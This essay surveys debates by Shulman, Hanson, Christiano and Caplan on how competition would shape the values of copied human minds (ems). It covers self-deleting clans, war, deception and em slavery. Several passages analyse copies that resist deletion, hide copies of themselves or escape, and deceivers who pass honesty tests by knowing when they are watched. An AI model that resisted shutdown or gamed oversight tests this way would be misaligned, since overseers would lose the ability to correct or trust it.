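The lineages in the table differ in what they want and in when they spend resources on it. Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, argued that a civilisation that wants to create happy lives can behave almost exactly like one that wants only to expand until there is nowhere left to go, then start creating those lives. He called the first Eudaimonians and the second Locusts, and imagined both sending out self-copying probes at the same time.

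The Eudaimonian probes would have to carry extra instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman guessed that these might add one part in a billion to the data on board. Since the data is a small part of a probe's mass, he guessed they might slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a trivial gap compared with the effects of chance collisions and uneven distances between stars.

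In an endless universe, even that penalty would eventually decide the outcome, as haste did in Hanson's model of colonisation. But the universe's expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so competition for new colonies has to end. Shulman added that as unclaimed space ran out, the Eudaimonians could stop burning resources for small gains in speed.

The same plan would work for the lineages in the table. Suppose growth must stop after 40 doublings because all the available matter is in use. A lineage that reinvests everything until then ends up with half the wealth instead of 6 percent, and can spend it on whatever it likes. If it gives up 10 percent of its growth rate from the 30th doubling on, it ends up with a third.

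The growing period would be grim for the copies who lived through it, but it would account for a small part of the total experience. If the population doubled every year, most of the copies would exist only in the last few years. All 40 years would contain about as much experience as the final population would have in 17 months.

Hanson commented under Shulman's post that the plan requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. But the forecasts about uploads concern copied humans, who would have to work without rest for 40 doublings and still want to stop. The lineage could keep a paused copy of its founder, who still loved music, and revive her at the end to take charge, much as in Bostrom's safety pact. By then the workers would control all the computers, so she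 would depend on their willingness to hand them over.

Christiano (2013), an AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to selection in general in *Why might the future be good?*, arguing that it favours patience rather than selfishness as such. Somebody who wants a universe of happy people and somebody who wants a universe full of copies of himself should both begin by gathering resources and defending them. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about the future may have more children as a way of influencing it. He thought selection has worked differently so far because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals and human parents, unlike copied minds, can't reliably pass on their values.

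The evidence that patience wins is thin. Hanson's 2018 post *Long Views Are Coming* argues that competition should eventually favour whoever can plan for the distant future. His examples range from animals planning part of a chase, to farmers saving seed for the spring, to modern organisations planning a few years ahead. Vallinder notes that these are few cases from which to project a trend. He cites research by Uwe Sunde and others that found more patient populations tend to have higher incomes and more capital. That fits Hanson's claim, but a correlation between countries doesn't show that patient lineages would displace impatient ones.

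Christiano was also optimistic about what patient people want. He guessed that if people bargained over their long-term preferences, the resulting future would be perhaps ten times worse by his standards than one shaped by his preferences alone, and probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals. He also thought that altruists might create most of the world's value with only 1 percent of its resources, since selfish people have little reason to bring large numbers of happy people into existence. If so, a decline in altruists' share of resources matters less than Bostrom feared, provided that the decline eventually stops.

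However, patience is compatible with almost any goal, including a fanatic's. While every lineage is growing as fast as it can, kind lineages behave the same as cruel ones, and the same as those that plan to trade honestly only until they are strong enough to seize everything. Selection therefore favors none of them, and their final shares depend mostly on their initial shares. The argument that patient altruists can survive competition applies equally to patient predators, who can gain more than altruists when their rivals stop expanding and start to enjoy themselves.

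The altruists would also need their copies to keep to the plan. If one copy in a thousand abandoned it at each doubling, 96 percent would still follow it after 40 doublings, but if one in twenty did, only 13 percent would. The copies that had abandoned it would keep expanding after the others stopped, and by then they could expand only by taking computers that belonged to somebody else.

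## Clans loyal enough to die for each other, 2010–2012

A clan could prevent most changes of mind among its copies by keeping their lives short. Each copy would start from the same saved original, work for an hour or a day, and then accept deletion. Shulman argued in 2010 that clans whose members were willing to live like this would produce far more than anyone else, and that the same willingness would make them formidable in war. He called such a clan a superorganism.

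### What a clan gains by deleting its own members

People work much better at some hours than at others. Suppose a copied lawyer still needs sleep and rest, works eight hours in every 24, and averages 60 percent of the pace of her best hour. The computer running her then produces as much work a day as she would in 4.8 of her best hours. Shulman proposed saving her state during the best hour and starting a copy from it whenever a short job came in. The clan would delete the copy when the job was done. Hanson later called such a copy a spur.

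If each spur lives for an hour and spends a quarter of it reading the file, the same computer yields 18 best hours a day, nearly four times as much. The clan can also recover most of the reading time by saving a new state after one copy has read the file, then making all the other spurs for that case from that state. Shulman thought the gain might be severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour. A clan that ran 100,000 computers this way would delete 2.4 million copies a day.

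He expected training to matter even more, because its gains accumulate. A clan could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, test them all, make the best performer the template for the next generation and delete the rest. If the copies' productivity after training varies with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the best of 1,000 copies will typically be about 16 percent better than average, and the best of a million about 24 percent, so repeating a small experiment is more effective than running one huge one. After ten generations of 1,000 copies each, the lawyers would be about 4.5 times as productive as the first one. This assumes that the differences between copies reflect lasting ability rather than luck, and that improvements don't run out. Some discoveries would work only on the mind the clan had experimented on, so rivals could not simply adopt them.

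Deletion also keeps a clan's values uniform. Suppose every hour of experience carries one chance in 100,000 of turning a copy against the clan. In a clan of a million lawyers who each work 2,000 hours a year for ten years, about 94,000 will have turned at any given time. If the clan instead uses spurs that are deleted after an hour, about five will have turned, because every new copy starts from the original. The clan can also find out in advance what the original will do by giving copies psychological tests and staged temptations and by observing their software directly.

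Training could undo some of this uniformity. The best performer in each generation becomes the ancestor of all later ones, so if the training that made her productive also made her ruthless, the whole clan becomes ruthless. Shulman worried that competition would force clans to adopt changes that raised output but risked insanity or altered values.

A superorganism could also limit its own numbers without help from the courts, because its members would hold back voluntarily. A clan that had trained the only lawyers worth hiring and stopped at 500,000 copies would earn $5 billion a year more than the copies cost to run, which could pay for more experiments. But any copy that cared mostly about itself and its descendants could gain by secretly making another. Patents might forbid this, but Shulman thought piracy would be more tempting than ever, because labour makes up a much larger share of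 business costs than software does now.

### Who would volunteer, and why they might take over

If a computer costs $10,000 a year, an hour of the ordinary lawyer's best work costs about $5.70, and an hour of the spurs' work costs about $1.50. If clients pay an hourly rate between those two figures, the superorganism makes money and the ordinary lawyer can't pay for her computer. In a subsistence market even a modest advantage would be enough, because nobody earns more than they need to keep running. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily become most of the emulated population in an unregulated market.

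A clan like this needs only one suitable founder. Shulman wrote that a soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Some people might not regard deletion as death. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters is psychological continuity, such as memories and intentions that carry on, not whether the later person is strictly the same one. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. Shulman noted that the duplicate in that case is the person's successor, whereas a spur leaves behind only siblings that do not remember its hour of life.

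Even a founder who cares only about her own descendants has reason to make them loyal to one another. If she makes two copies and cares equally about both, her own goals are better served if each cares about the other as much as about itself. She can use the training experiments to instill that loyalty.

Governments might ban the practice, but Shulman thought only a singleton could make a ban last, for much the same reason Bostrom gave. A country that allowed superorganisms could soon outgrow the others, and might then disarm them.

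### A war that kills nine in ten

Shulman imagined two powers, one populated by superorganisms and the other by minds that care mainly about themselves. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Each self-concerned mind would face a 90 percent chance of death, so the threat of retaliation deters them. Members of a superorganism would see those deaths as no worse than the deletion and replacement they go through every day.

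If each side has 100,000 computers, the attacker is left with 10,000. Growing back to 100,000 takes about 3.3 doublings, or ten weeks if its economy doubles every three weeks, and by then it has no rival. Backups would not make self-concerned minds as brave as the members of a superorganism, who don't mind which copies run. After the war there would be computers for only a tenth of the self-concerned minds, and the survivors could fill each new machine with copies of themselves instead of reviving the dead.

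The readiness to die that makes a clan cheap to employ also makes it hard to deter. In Shulman's market, selection rewards hard work and frugality, not aggression, but the clan still becomes dangerous. Its customers could not tell from decades of honest service whether it would attack once it was able to. Such a clan need not want to conquer anybody, but if it did, the threat of retaliation would no longer hold it back.

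The example depends heavily on there being only two powers. Suppose there are several equal powers, and one destroys another while the rest stay out of it.

| Equal powers before the war | Attacker's share before | Attacker's share after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 9% |
| 5 | 20% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

If one of three clans attacks another, the clan that stays out of the war ends up ten times as large as the attacker. The attacker could avoid this by capturing more than two fifths of its victim's computers intact, or by destroying all its rivals at once. Otherwise, a clan that cared only about its own long-run growth would leave the fighting to others. A population of many clans would therefore be safer than one with two, even if every clan were fearless.

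Shulman also thought that self-sacrifice could make treaties easier to enforce. Two governments that distrust each other may fail to agree on a weapons ban because neither will let the other's inspectors see its secrets. If each government consists of copies of one mind, they can send joint inspection teams with members from both clans. The team runs inside a program that anyone can read and that prevents tampering. Its messages are short and public, so nobody can hide secrets in them, and each member can raise the alarm without the others' consent. After an inspection, both governments restore the inspectors to their earlier saved states, which erases whatever they learned. The inspectors must accept losing that part of their lives.

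Clans could thus keep agreements with outsiders they didn't trust. Shulman expected that linking many clans this way could produce a singleton, which might prevent the ruinous competition that Bostrom feared. The same methods could supply one incorruptible police officer for every resident, to enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. He therefore suggested choosing and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence, since their values might last. Erasing the inspectors' memories would protect secrets only if each side were sure that the other had kept no copy of what its inspector saw.

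### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but thought the improvement might be small and hard to achieve. Organisms and organisations usually share values more closely on a small scale than on a large one. For example, values are more unified within a brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. He took this as a sign that keeping values the same gets harder as groups grow. Minds with identical values can still coordinate badly, for instance because they know different things.

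Hanson's main economic objection was that brief copies of one central mind would be slow to innovate. Workers adapt to their different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. He also doubted that trainers could easily make people more loyal. Evolution and culture have been fitting human minds to loyal teams for a long time, so pushing further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

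Shulman's clan could respond by keeping many templates, one for each speciality, and making spurs from all of them. But each template would need time to learn its speciality, and it could turn against the clan during that time. Suppose a clan needs 1,000 specialists, each with five years' experience, or 10,000 working hours. If each has the same one-in-100,000 chance per hour of turning against the clan, about 95 will have done so before the clan copies them, and every spur made from those 95 will be disloyal too. Tests that catch nine in ten would still miss nine or ten bad templates. A clan can therefore easily have either varied skills or uniform values, but it needs good tests to have both.

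Hanson also argued that most of the gains Shulman described were available from property, contracts and trade. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and this system didn't require them to love their competitors. An emulation could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay. Minds that accepted such deals peacefully would have an advantage, but this would require much less loyalty than a superorganism would. Clans would already need law to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying it among copies of one person would cost little more.

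This is a good answer to the argument about production, because whoever controls the computer can stop a spur whether or not it has changed its mind. But a reluctant spur might still cause trouble in its last few minutes by hiding a copy of itself or threatening to ruin the contract it was drafting. If guarding against this used up 5 percent of a clan's output, a clan of volunteers would have a 5 percent advantage, enough to take over a population within a few hundred rounds of copying. Hanson's "small" cost and Shulman's "modest" advantage could be the same number. Loyal clans would win only if the agility and innovation they lost through loyalty reduced their output by less than that.

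Hanson's post has no comparable answer to the war example. He granted that the gains from coordination could be huge in war, and said that sharing values might not be necessary to get them. Contracts help explain how a ruler could lead unwilling minds into war. A dictator with a protected backup does not have to persuade the 90 percent. Self-concern deters people from war only where they have some say in the decision, so the difference between the two powers may be smaller than Shulman supposed. But contracts among clans depend on a court that can punish all of them, and Shulman's war is between powers with no court above them.

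In his conclusion Hanson accepted that some loyalty would arise naturally. If training is expensive, all the workers in some range of jobs will be copies of one highly trained mind and will find it somewhat easier to agree. He saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation. One of his readers added that shared values are not enough to make a superorganism, because copies of a psychopath, or of someone who puts the individual above everything, would have identical values and still not form one.

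If emulations existed, researchers could settle part of the dispute by measuring how fast a copy's skills improve compared with how fast its values drift, how reliably tests detect disloyalty, and how often spurs resist. A willingness to die for the clan would be most valuable where experience matters little, tests are easy to run and courts are weak. Strong courts and jobs that reward years of learning would favour Hanson's clans, whose members trust one another somewhat more than they trust strangers and otherwise rely on contracts.

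### Aphids that defend at home and cheat abroad

In his January 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared superorganisms to social insects and multicellular bodies. Aphids are the closest match among insects, because they reproduce by cloning for much of the year. Some live in galls, hollow growths that a founding mother induces on a leaf or its stalk. In some of these species, young soldier aphids attack predators, clear out waste and often die without reproducing.

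According to Johnson, Whitfield and colleagues (2002), in *Clonal mixing in the soldier-producing aphid Pemphigus spyrothecae*, self-sacrificing soldier castes have evolved at least 17 separate times among aphids. Yet only about 60 of some 4,400 species have them. Hamilton's rule predicts that help between clones should evolve easily, but most aphid clones don't produce soldiers. Those that do belong to two subfamilies that form galls, which suggests that self-sacrifice needs a home worth defending and walls that keep most strangers out.

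Gall walls don't keep out all intruders. In 2001 Patrick Abbot, James Withgott and Nancy Moran reported on seven galls of another aphid species, *Pemphigus obesinymphae*. According to Johnson and colleagues' summary, on average 41 percent of the aphids were not descended from the gall's founder. These intruders held back from defending the gall and grew up faster. Members of the species do defend their own clone at home, so this is a natural example of a clan that is loyal to itself and exploits others. The behaviour also depends on location, as Uematsu and colleagues note that these aphids can detect that they are among strangers only after moving to a different colony.

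Such mixing varies widely between species. Johnson and colleagues put sticky barriers around galls of *Pemphigus spyrothecae* in England and found that an outsider got in about once every six weeks. They also genotyped 277 aphids from 13 other galls. On average, 10.4 percent were outsiders, but the figure ranged from none to 59 percent. All the migrants they trapped between galls were soldiers. The researchers suggest that natural selection may have favored clones that send out soldiers as insurance against losing the home gall. If so, the soldiers that die for their own clan also invade others.

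How much harm the intruders do is less clear. For *A Comparative Approach to Understanding the Evolution of Social Behavior* (2014), Lawson marked 50 galls of *P. obesinymphae* at two sites and added 50 foreign aphids, taken from one to four other colonies, to most of them. In the control galls she removed 50 residents and returned them. The galls with foreigners did not differ significantly from the controls in aphid numbers, winged offspring or survival. She also used sticky barriers to keep migrants out of half the galls of three species. Only the species that biologists usually class as non-social did significantly better with the barrier. Earlier observations had linked intruders to weaker galls, and an experiment of this size could miss a moderate effect, but a cooperative colony may tolerate some freeloaders with little harm.

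Copied people would differ from aphids in ways that could favour either cooperation or predation. They would be better at recognising strangers, so freeloading in another clan's data centre would be harder than in another clone's gall. They could also plan invasions and retaliate against them. Their loyalty could change in an afternoon, whereas an aphid's depends mostly on inherited rules.

### Cheats inside a body

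A human body is a clone of trillions of cells, most of which give up reproducing for good so that a few can. Even in a superorganism this cooperative, some cells cheat. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on five arrangements that keep a body together: cells limit their own division, die when they should, do specialised work, share resources and maintain their surroundings. Cancer cells break all five. For example, they survive when they should die, and they get extra blood vessels to grow towards them.

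The researchers reviewed reports from all seven lineages in which complex multicellular life evolved, including fungi and seaweeds, and found cancer-like growths in each. Among more than 9,000 animal post-mortems, 2.8 percent of mammals, 2.2 percent of reptiles and 1.9 percent of birds had cancer. Cells that start with identical genes can therefore stop cooperating, because every division can introduce a mutation, and a mutation that makes a cell multiply faster spreads within the body even as it harms it.

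A superorganism would face the same problem whenever a copy refused to be deleted. The clan with 100,000 computers would make about 876 million spurs a year. If one in a hundred million refused and escaped, about nine a year would be free to copy themselves. Selection within the clan would favour these escapees over the obedient copies.

However, bodies also show that policing can work on a huge scale, which is evidence against Hanson's view that unity becomes too hard to maintain as groups grow. Elephants have about 100 times as many cells as humans and whales about 1,000 times as many, but they don't get proportionally more cancer. Elephants carry many copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. Researchers had found no malignant tumours in more than 380 post-mortems of laboratory naked mole rats, although other scientists had seen early growths. Bodies also divide some tissues into small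 units, each renewed by a few stem cells, so a mutant cell in one unit has trouble spreading to others. A clan could do something similar by making all its spurs from a few guarded templates and forbidding spurs to copy themselves.

*Principles of cooperation across systems*, an article by Aktipis, suggests that cells in advanced cancers may evolve to cooperate again in the service of the tumour. Some might stop dividing to help the cells they descend from. Members of a branch that broke away from a clan might likewise cooperate and sacrifice themselves for one another while preying on the clan they came from.

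Cancer looks like too mild a warning for clans of copied minds in one respect. A tumour normally dies with its host, so it can't build on its success, but an escaped branch could rent computers elsewhere and keep running indefinitely. However, a clan can check its copies for errors before running them, which bodies cannot do with their cells, so in that respect cancer is too harsh a warning.

### Twins and the prisoner's dilemma

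Identical twins are the closest humans come to being copies of each other. *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999) reports on 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged from about 11 to 83, who played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and did so more consistently. The study also examined whether similar intelligence or social closeness might explain the difference.

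Identical twins also seem better at agreeing without talking, which would help a clan that wanted to conspire. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age, all between 7 and 13. The children answered questions on their own and then tried to give the answer their partner would give. The identical twins agreed more than the others by several measures.

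In a larger experiment, reported in *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018), 139 identical and 302 fraternal same-sex pairs aged six and a half did a task for their own benefit and then for their twin's. Identical twins did not work significantly harder for each other than fraternal twins did. The researchers thought the expectation of getting something back explained the children's helpfulness better than shared genes did. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because the tasks differed and young children may behave differently from adults.

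At best, the twin studies support the modest part of Shulman's argument, that very similar people cooperate more easily. They did not test whether twins would die for each other or rob a third person. Twins share genes but not memories, so they are less alike than two recent copies of the same mind. Twins have also usually known each other all their lives, whereas copies made from the same scan in different cities might never meet.

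### Altruism that comes with hostility

Aphids and cancer show that loyalty to one's own kind can exist alongside exploitation of others. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles asked whether one might depend on the other. They simulated groups of early humans in which each person was either altruistic or not, and either hostile or tolerant towards outsiders. Altruists made sacrifices that benefited their whole group. Tolerant people gained from trading with other groups, and hostile people gave up those gains. Groups with many hostile members were more likely to get into fights, and the side with more hostile altruists tended to win because they did the fighting.

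Within a group, altruists do worse than selfish members who share the benefits without contributing, and people hostile to outsiders do worse than those who trade with them. Choi and Bowles found that, under conditions they considered likely for our ancestors, neither trait could spread alone, but the two could spread together because groups with many people who had both won wars and took the losers' land. The simulated populations tended to end up either with many hostile altruists and frequent war, or with mostly tolerant, selfish people and frequent trade.

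If clans evolved like the groups in Choi and Bowles's model, self-sacrifice would be a warning sign, because the most loyal clans would be the likeliest to attack outsiders. But altruism evolves through war in that model because group members are only slightly related. Copies have a relatedness of 1, so selection favors helping one another even if no clan ever fights. In a peaceful economy, Shulman's superorganisms could evolve through trade alone, and hostility to customers would lose them business. The model fits better where courts are weak and wars are frequent, since clans that combine self-sacrifice with hostility to outsiders would have the advantage that Choi and Bowles describe.

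The model also matters because emulations would be scanned from people. The model is a simulation, and researchers still dispute how common war was among early humans. But if Choi and Bowles are right, people who are unusually ready to die for their group may also tend to be unusually hostile to outsiders. A company that looked for volunteers willing to be deleted for the clan could then end up scanning people with both traits, even if it wanted only workers. If it recognized this risk, it could test volunteers for hostility before making a million copies.

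## The Age of Em, 2016: content workaholics or docile slaves?

Hanson expected employers to look for good workers, not for people ready to die for a clan. *The Age of Em* largely forecasts who those workers would be and how they would live. Hanson expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each widely known by a single name, such as John. In a population of a trillion, the average clan would have up to a billion members, so much would depend on the characters of the 1,000 people they were copied from.

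### The people employers would copy

Hanson looks at which people are most productive today and assumes that employers would copy people like them. He therefore expects ems to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, calm and persistent, and also married, religious and good at getting up early. Some of these traits may result from success rather than cause it. For example, a steady income makes it easier to marry. This hardly matters to an employer who copies someone already successful, because the copy has all the original's traits.

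Hanson also expects most working ems to have lived for 50 years or more, as they experience time. Most jobs have an age at which people do them best, and an employer can keep making copies of somebody at that age. Even painters can peak at different ages. A passage that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives 46 to 52 for those who work by experiment and 24 to 34 for those who start from a concept. A middle-aged population should contain fewer predators because, Hanson notes, older people lie less, commit fewer crimes, trust others more and prefer peace to excitement.

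Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of every subjective day, because they would be poor and competing with others willing to work as long. Humans have worked similar hours. Hanson says in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week at their jobs between about 1820 and 1850, equivalent to about 12 hours a day for six days.

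Short-lived copies called spurs would do most of the work. Hanson estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three, although the clan would lose whatever each spur learned. He derives their typical lifespan from research on fatigue. Mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent a minute during work and recovers by about 1 percent a minute during rest. An hour's work therefore lowers it by 6 percent, which a six-minute break restores, and a spur that ends after an hour doesn't need that break.

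As in his 1994 essay, Hanson expects selection to favour people who don't mind such endings. Ems would think of a spur's end as choosing not to remember part of their life. This attitude would spread whether or not it was correct, so its popularity would not be evidence that ending a spur is harmless.

### Would they enjoy it?

Hanson argues that most of these lives would be good, partly because of the hardships ems could avoid. In the passages that Econlib quotes, he points out that poor ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness, grime or sudden death. They could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places, and poverty would not mark them as failures because nearly everybody would be poor.

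Ems could also retire very cheaply by running slowly. In Alexander's example, a year at full human speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. At 1 percent interest, the savings earn 10 cents a year, which pays for a thousandth of full speed. The em can live on that indefinitely, but it experiences less than nine hours a year, so a war or a bankruptcy could end its retirement after what feels like a few days.

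Hanson's more interesting argument is that selection itself would favour happy people, because productive people tend to be happier. Two well-known studies suggest that happiness is partly a cause of productivity. In 2015 the economists Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi reported experiments in which they paid people for each correct sum. Participants chosen at random to be cheered up beforehand, for instance with a comedy clip, got about 12 percent more done. The economists Clement Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward followed about 1,800 sales staff in British Telecom's call centres, who reported their mood every week for six months. They estimated that workers sold about 13 percent more when they were happy, without working longer hours. To check that mood was the cause, they used gloomy weather visible through the office windows, which worsened workers' moods but had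 little to do with the customers, who were elsewhere.

Copying would make this effect much easier to exploit. An employer could start every spur from a state saved while the worker was cheerful. If the extra 12 percent lasted for the hour that a spur lives, cheerful spurs would soon displace gloomy ones at almost no expense. In a more elaborate version that Alexander describes, one copy spends every day on holiday, and each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every worker remembers a life of almost constant holidays, yet 99.9 percent of the copies are at work at any moment. Nearly all of the clan's experience is work, so whether its lives are good depends largely on whether the workers enjoy it.

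The evidence on that is mixed. Most workers around the world say they are fairly satisfied with their jobs, but when people report how they feel through the day, work is among the least enjoyable things they do. People can also work long hours for quite different reasons. *Workaholic, or Just Hard Worker?* distinguishes work enthusiasts, who get relatively high satisfaction from their long hours, from workaholics, who get relatively little. *Workaholism* (Taris and de Jonge, 2023), a review of 50 years of research, similarly defines workaholics as people who are driven to work by internal pressure and keep thinking about work when they stop. *7 Signs you're a Workaholic* (Dashnaw) describes a study that asked 139 office workers about their mood up to six times a day for three days and found that the workaholics felt worse.

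Taris and de Jonge conclude that workaholics perform no better than others and may well perform worse. That supports Hanson, because an employer choosing by results would then copy the enthusiasts. But compulsive work may lower performance mainly by damaging health and sleep, and a short-lived spur escapes both. An employer who restarted a compulsive worker every hour from a rested state might get the drive without the decline. Employers would then have no reason to prefer people who love the work to people who can't stop.

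Workaholics might also lose their enthusiasm in a world of copies. A reader of an earlier Overcoming Bias post suggested that many workaholics are trying to rise above others, and wondered what would happen to that motive in someone surrounded by billions of copies of himself. The reader thought employers might do better with someone who enjoyed work less but could cope with not being special.

### Honest workers and good actors

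Research on personality at work gives some support to Hanson's forecast, against the fear that ruthless people would win. Psychologists group three unpleasant traits as the "dark triad": Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples, totalling 43,907 people, from reports published between 1951 and 2011. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism or psychopathy did their jobs consistently worse, and dark traits were associated with more theft, sabotage and other behaviour that harms an employer. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) reports another meta-analysis, in which people with more psychopathic traits performed worse, helped colleagues less and did more harm. The research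 summarised in Stewart-Williams's *Personality at Work* identifies conscientiousness as the trait most strongly linked to good performance.

However, the links between dark traits and performance are weak. O'Boyle and colleagues estimate correlations of about −0.1 for psychopathy and −0.07 for Machiavellianism, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. With a correlation of −0.1, selecting for performance would reduce the share of psychopaths without eliminating them. If employers chose 1,000 founders at random, about ten would come from the most psychopathic 1 percent of humanity. If they chose only people whose performance was one in a million, and psychopathy and performance both followed a bell curve, the number would fall to about two, though those two founders' clans might still have two billion members between them.

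The studies may also miss the most capable deceivers, who score well on questionnaires and impress their supervisors. People with dark traits often seem like good employees and charismatic leaders at first. Their colleagues change their minds only after working with them for a while, and a spur would be gone by then. A clan's long record would give employers more evidence, but its members would share a talent for deception as well as a reputation.

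Repeated testing could even make things worse. Suppose an employer gives candidates 100 tests of honesty and rejects anyone who fails one. Ordinary honest people get careless and fail each test 2 percent of the time, so only about 13 percent of them pass all 100. Deceivers, who make up 1 percent of the candidates, know when they are being watched and never fail, so they make up 7 percent of those who pass. With 200 tests, they would make up 36 percent. Demanding a perfect record therefore selects people who care intensely about their record, including some who care about nothing else.

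Hanson expects ems at work to behave like people who gain and keep power today, who flatter their bosses more, criticise them less and promote themselves harder. Bosses who enjoyed flattery would find it harder to tell real loyalty from feigned loyalty.

He also describes ways to detect pretense. Ems could read the surface of one another's minds by putting corresponding brain areas into matching states. Spurs could audit private records and report only whether anything was wrong. Ems would agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they couldn't distinguish from reality, so an em that met an unusual temptation would suspect a test and behave especially loyally.

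That last method works better for small temptations than for large ones. If a theft would gain a clan $1 million and failing a test would lose it contracts worth $100 million, even a purely selfish clan would not steal as long as more than 1 percent of such opportunities were tests. For a theft worth $10 billion, more than 99 percent would have to be tests. Ems might therefore rarely be dishonest in everyday matters but still be willing to commit one enormous fraud.

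### Caplan's robot-like workers

Caplan, Hanson's friend and colleague, agreed that employers would choose whom to copy but thought Hanson had misjudged whom they would pick. At Econlib in June 2016, he asked why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, people with hardly any personal life who are content to serve without complaint. He also asked why their owners would not motivate them with threats of pain and death. In July he argued in five steps that a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

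Caplan argues that most people feel little for anything that isn't human, so neither they nor their laws would treat ems as people. He later wrote at Econlib that he expected ems to be treated worse than animals, and more like characters in a video game. He also argues that humans would initially control which brains to copy and what the copies woke up to, and would be free to enslave them.

The third and fourth steps concern information. An owner who doesn't know how much a slave can do has trouble setting quotas. In Caplan's example, from his second reply at Econlib, an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine in ten. Owners therefore resorted to rewards and leniency. Copying would solve this problem, because an owner could make a few dozen copies of one worker, offer them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and demand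 the same from every later copy. Caplan's last step is that this arrangement would persist, because ems would be bred for docility, as farm animals are, and would be unlikely to organise a revolt.

Caplan thinks ems would not be conscious, so he sees this as a happy future in which humans are rich and safe and nobody suffers. He expects docile ems to leave human property alone, but thinks Hanson's more independent ems would probably seize it. To anyone who thinks ems would be conscious, the same future is cooperative towards outsiders but horrible for the workers.

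But a docile worker isn't necessarily honest. One who does whatever the owner wants will defraud customers or attack a rival's computers if the owner wants that. Caplan's best historical example illustrates the problem. He argues that terror can motivate people to do complex work if they aren't free to quit, and points to the Soviet physicists who feared execution if they failed to build a nuclear bomb for Stalin, and built one quickly. If most ems were docile slaves, whether predators or honest workers won would depend on their owners, and on which owners could afford the most computers.

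### What slavery was good for

Hanson first replied that threats of pain help mostly with routine physical work. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive, and nobody gets good work out of them by torture. Caplan answered that studies of motivation cover people who can quit, so they can't show what terror would do to people who can't. This fair criticism also applies to the happiness experiments, which didn't compare the effect of a comedy clip with that of a death threat.

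Caplan told Hanson to read the literature on slavery, and Hanson did. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he divides ownership of a person into control of that person's pain, actions and income. Under "full control", typical of galleys, mines and cotton fields, the slave decided almost nothing and the owner used pain to force unpleasant work. Under "mixed control", more common for domestic slaves and complex jobs, slaves made many of their own decisions, were rarely punished and could keep some earnings. Other owners let slaves find their own work in return for fixed payments or a share of their income, which made them more like debtors. Some sold slaves their freedom.

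Hanson concluded that slave owners used full control where the work was simple and easy to measure. He expected most em jobs to be complex, and thought workers who had to use judgement, or could quietly sabotage something valuable, would need better reasons to cooperate than fear. He thought debt would serve employers well enough. He still expected some jobs in a huge economy to suit full control, and admitted that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill all of them.

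Hanson put slaves at about 10 percent of the population of the American South. Bradley Hansen's *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) corrected this, giving figures from 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina, and pointed out that the South had well-developed credit markets. Hanson had suggested that planters did not turn their slaves into debtors because credit markets were bad or because full control was productive on plantations. Hansen's correction leaves only the second explanation, which supports the idea that where work is simple enough, competition can favour the harshest form of slavery.

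Hanson found no data that measured docility directly, but slave prices offer some evidence about it. Buyers paid more for artisans, which supports his view that skill mattered, and more for slaves whom the seller guaranteed not to run away, which suggests that submission was also worth money. Hanson relied instead on modern personality research, which treats docility as part of a trait called passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to new ideas. Of these traits, only agreeableness is associated with better work in most jobs.

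The profit from slavery would also depend on what free ems earned, because an owner gains only the difference between a free worker's pay and the cost of running a copy. A copy of a lawyer costs $10,000 a year to run, and enslaving one is profitable as long as the work lost to fear and resentment, plus the cost of guards, stays below the share shown here.

| Pay of a free lawyer | Share of output an owner can afford to lose |
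|---|---|
| $40,000 | 75% |
| $20,000 | 50% |
| $12,000 | 17% |
| $10,100 | 1% |

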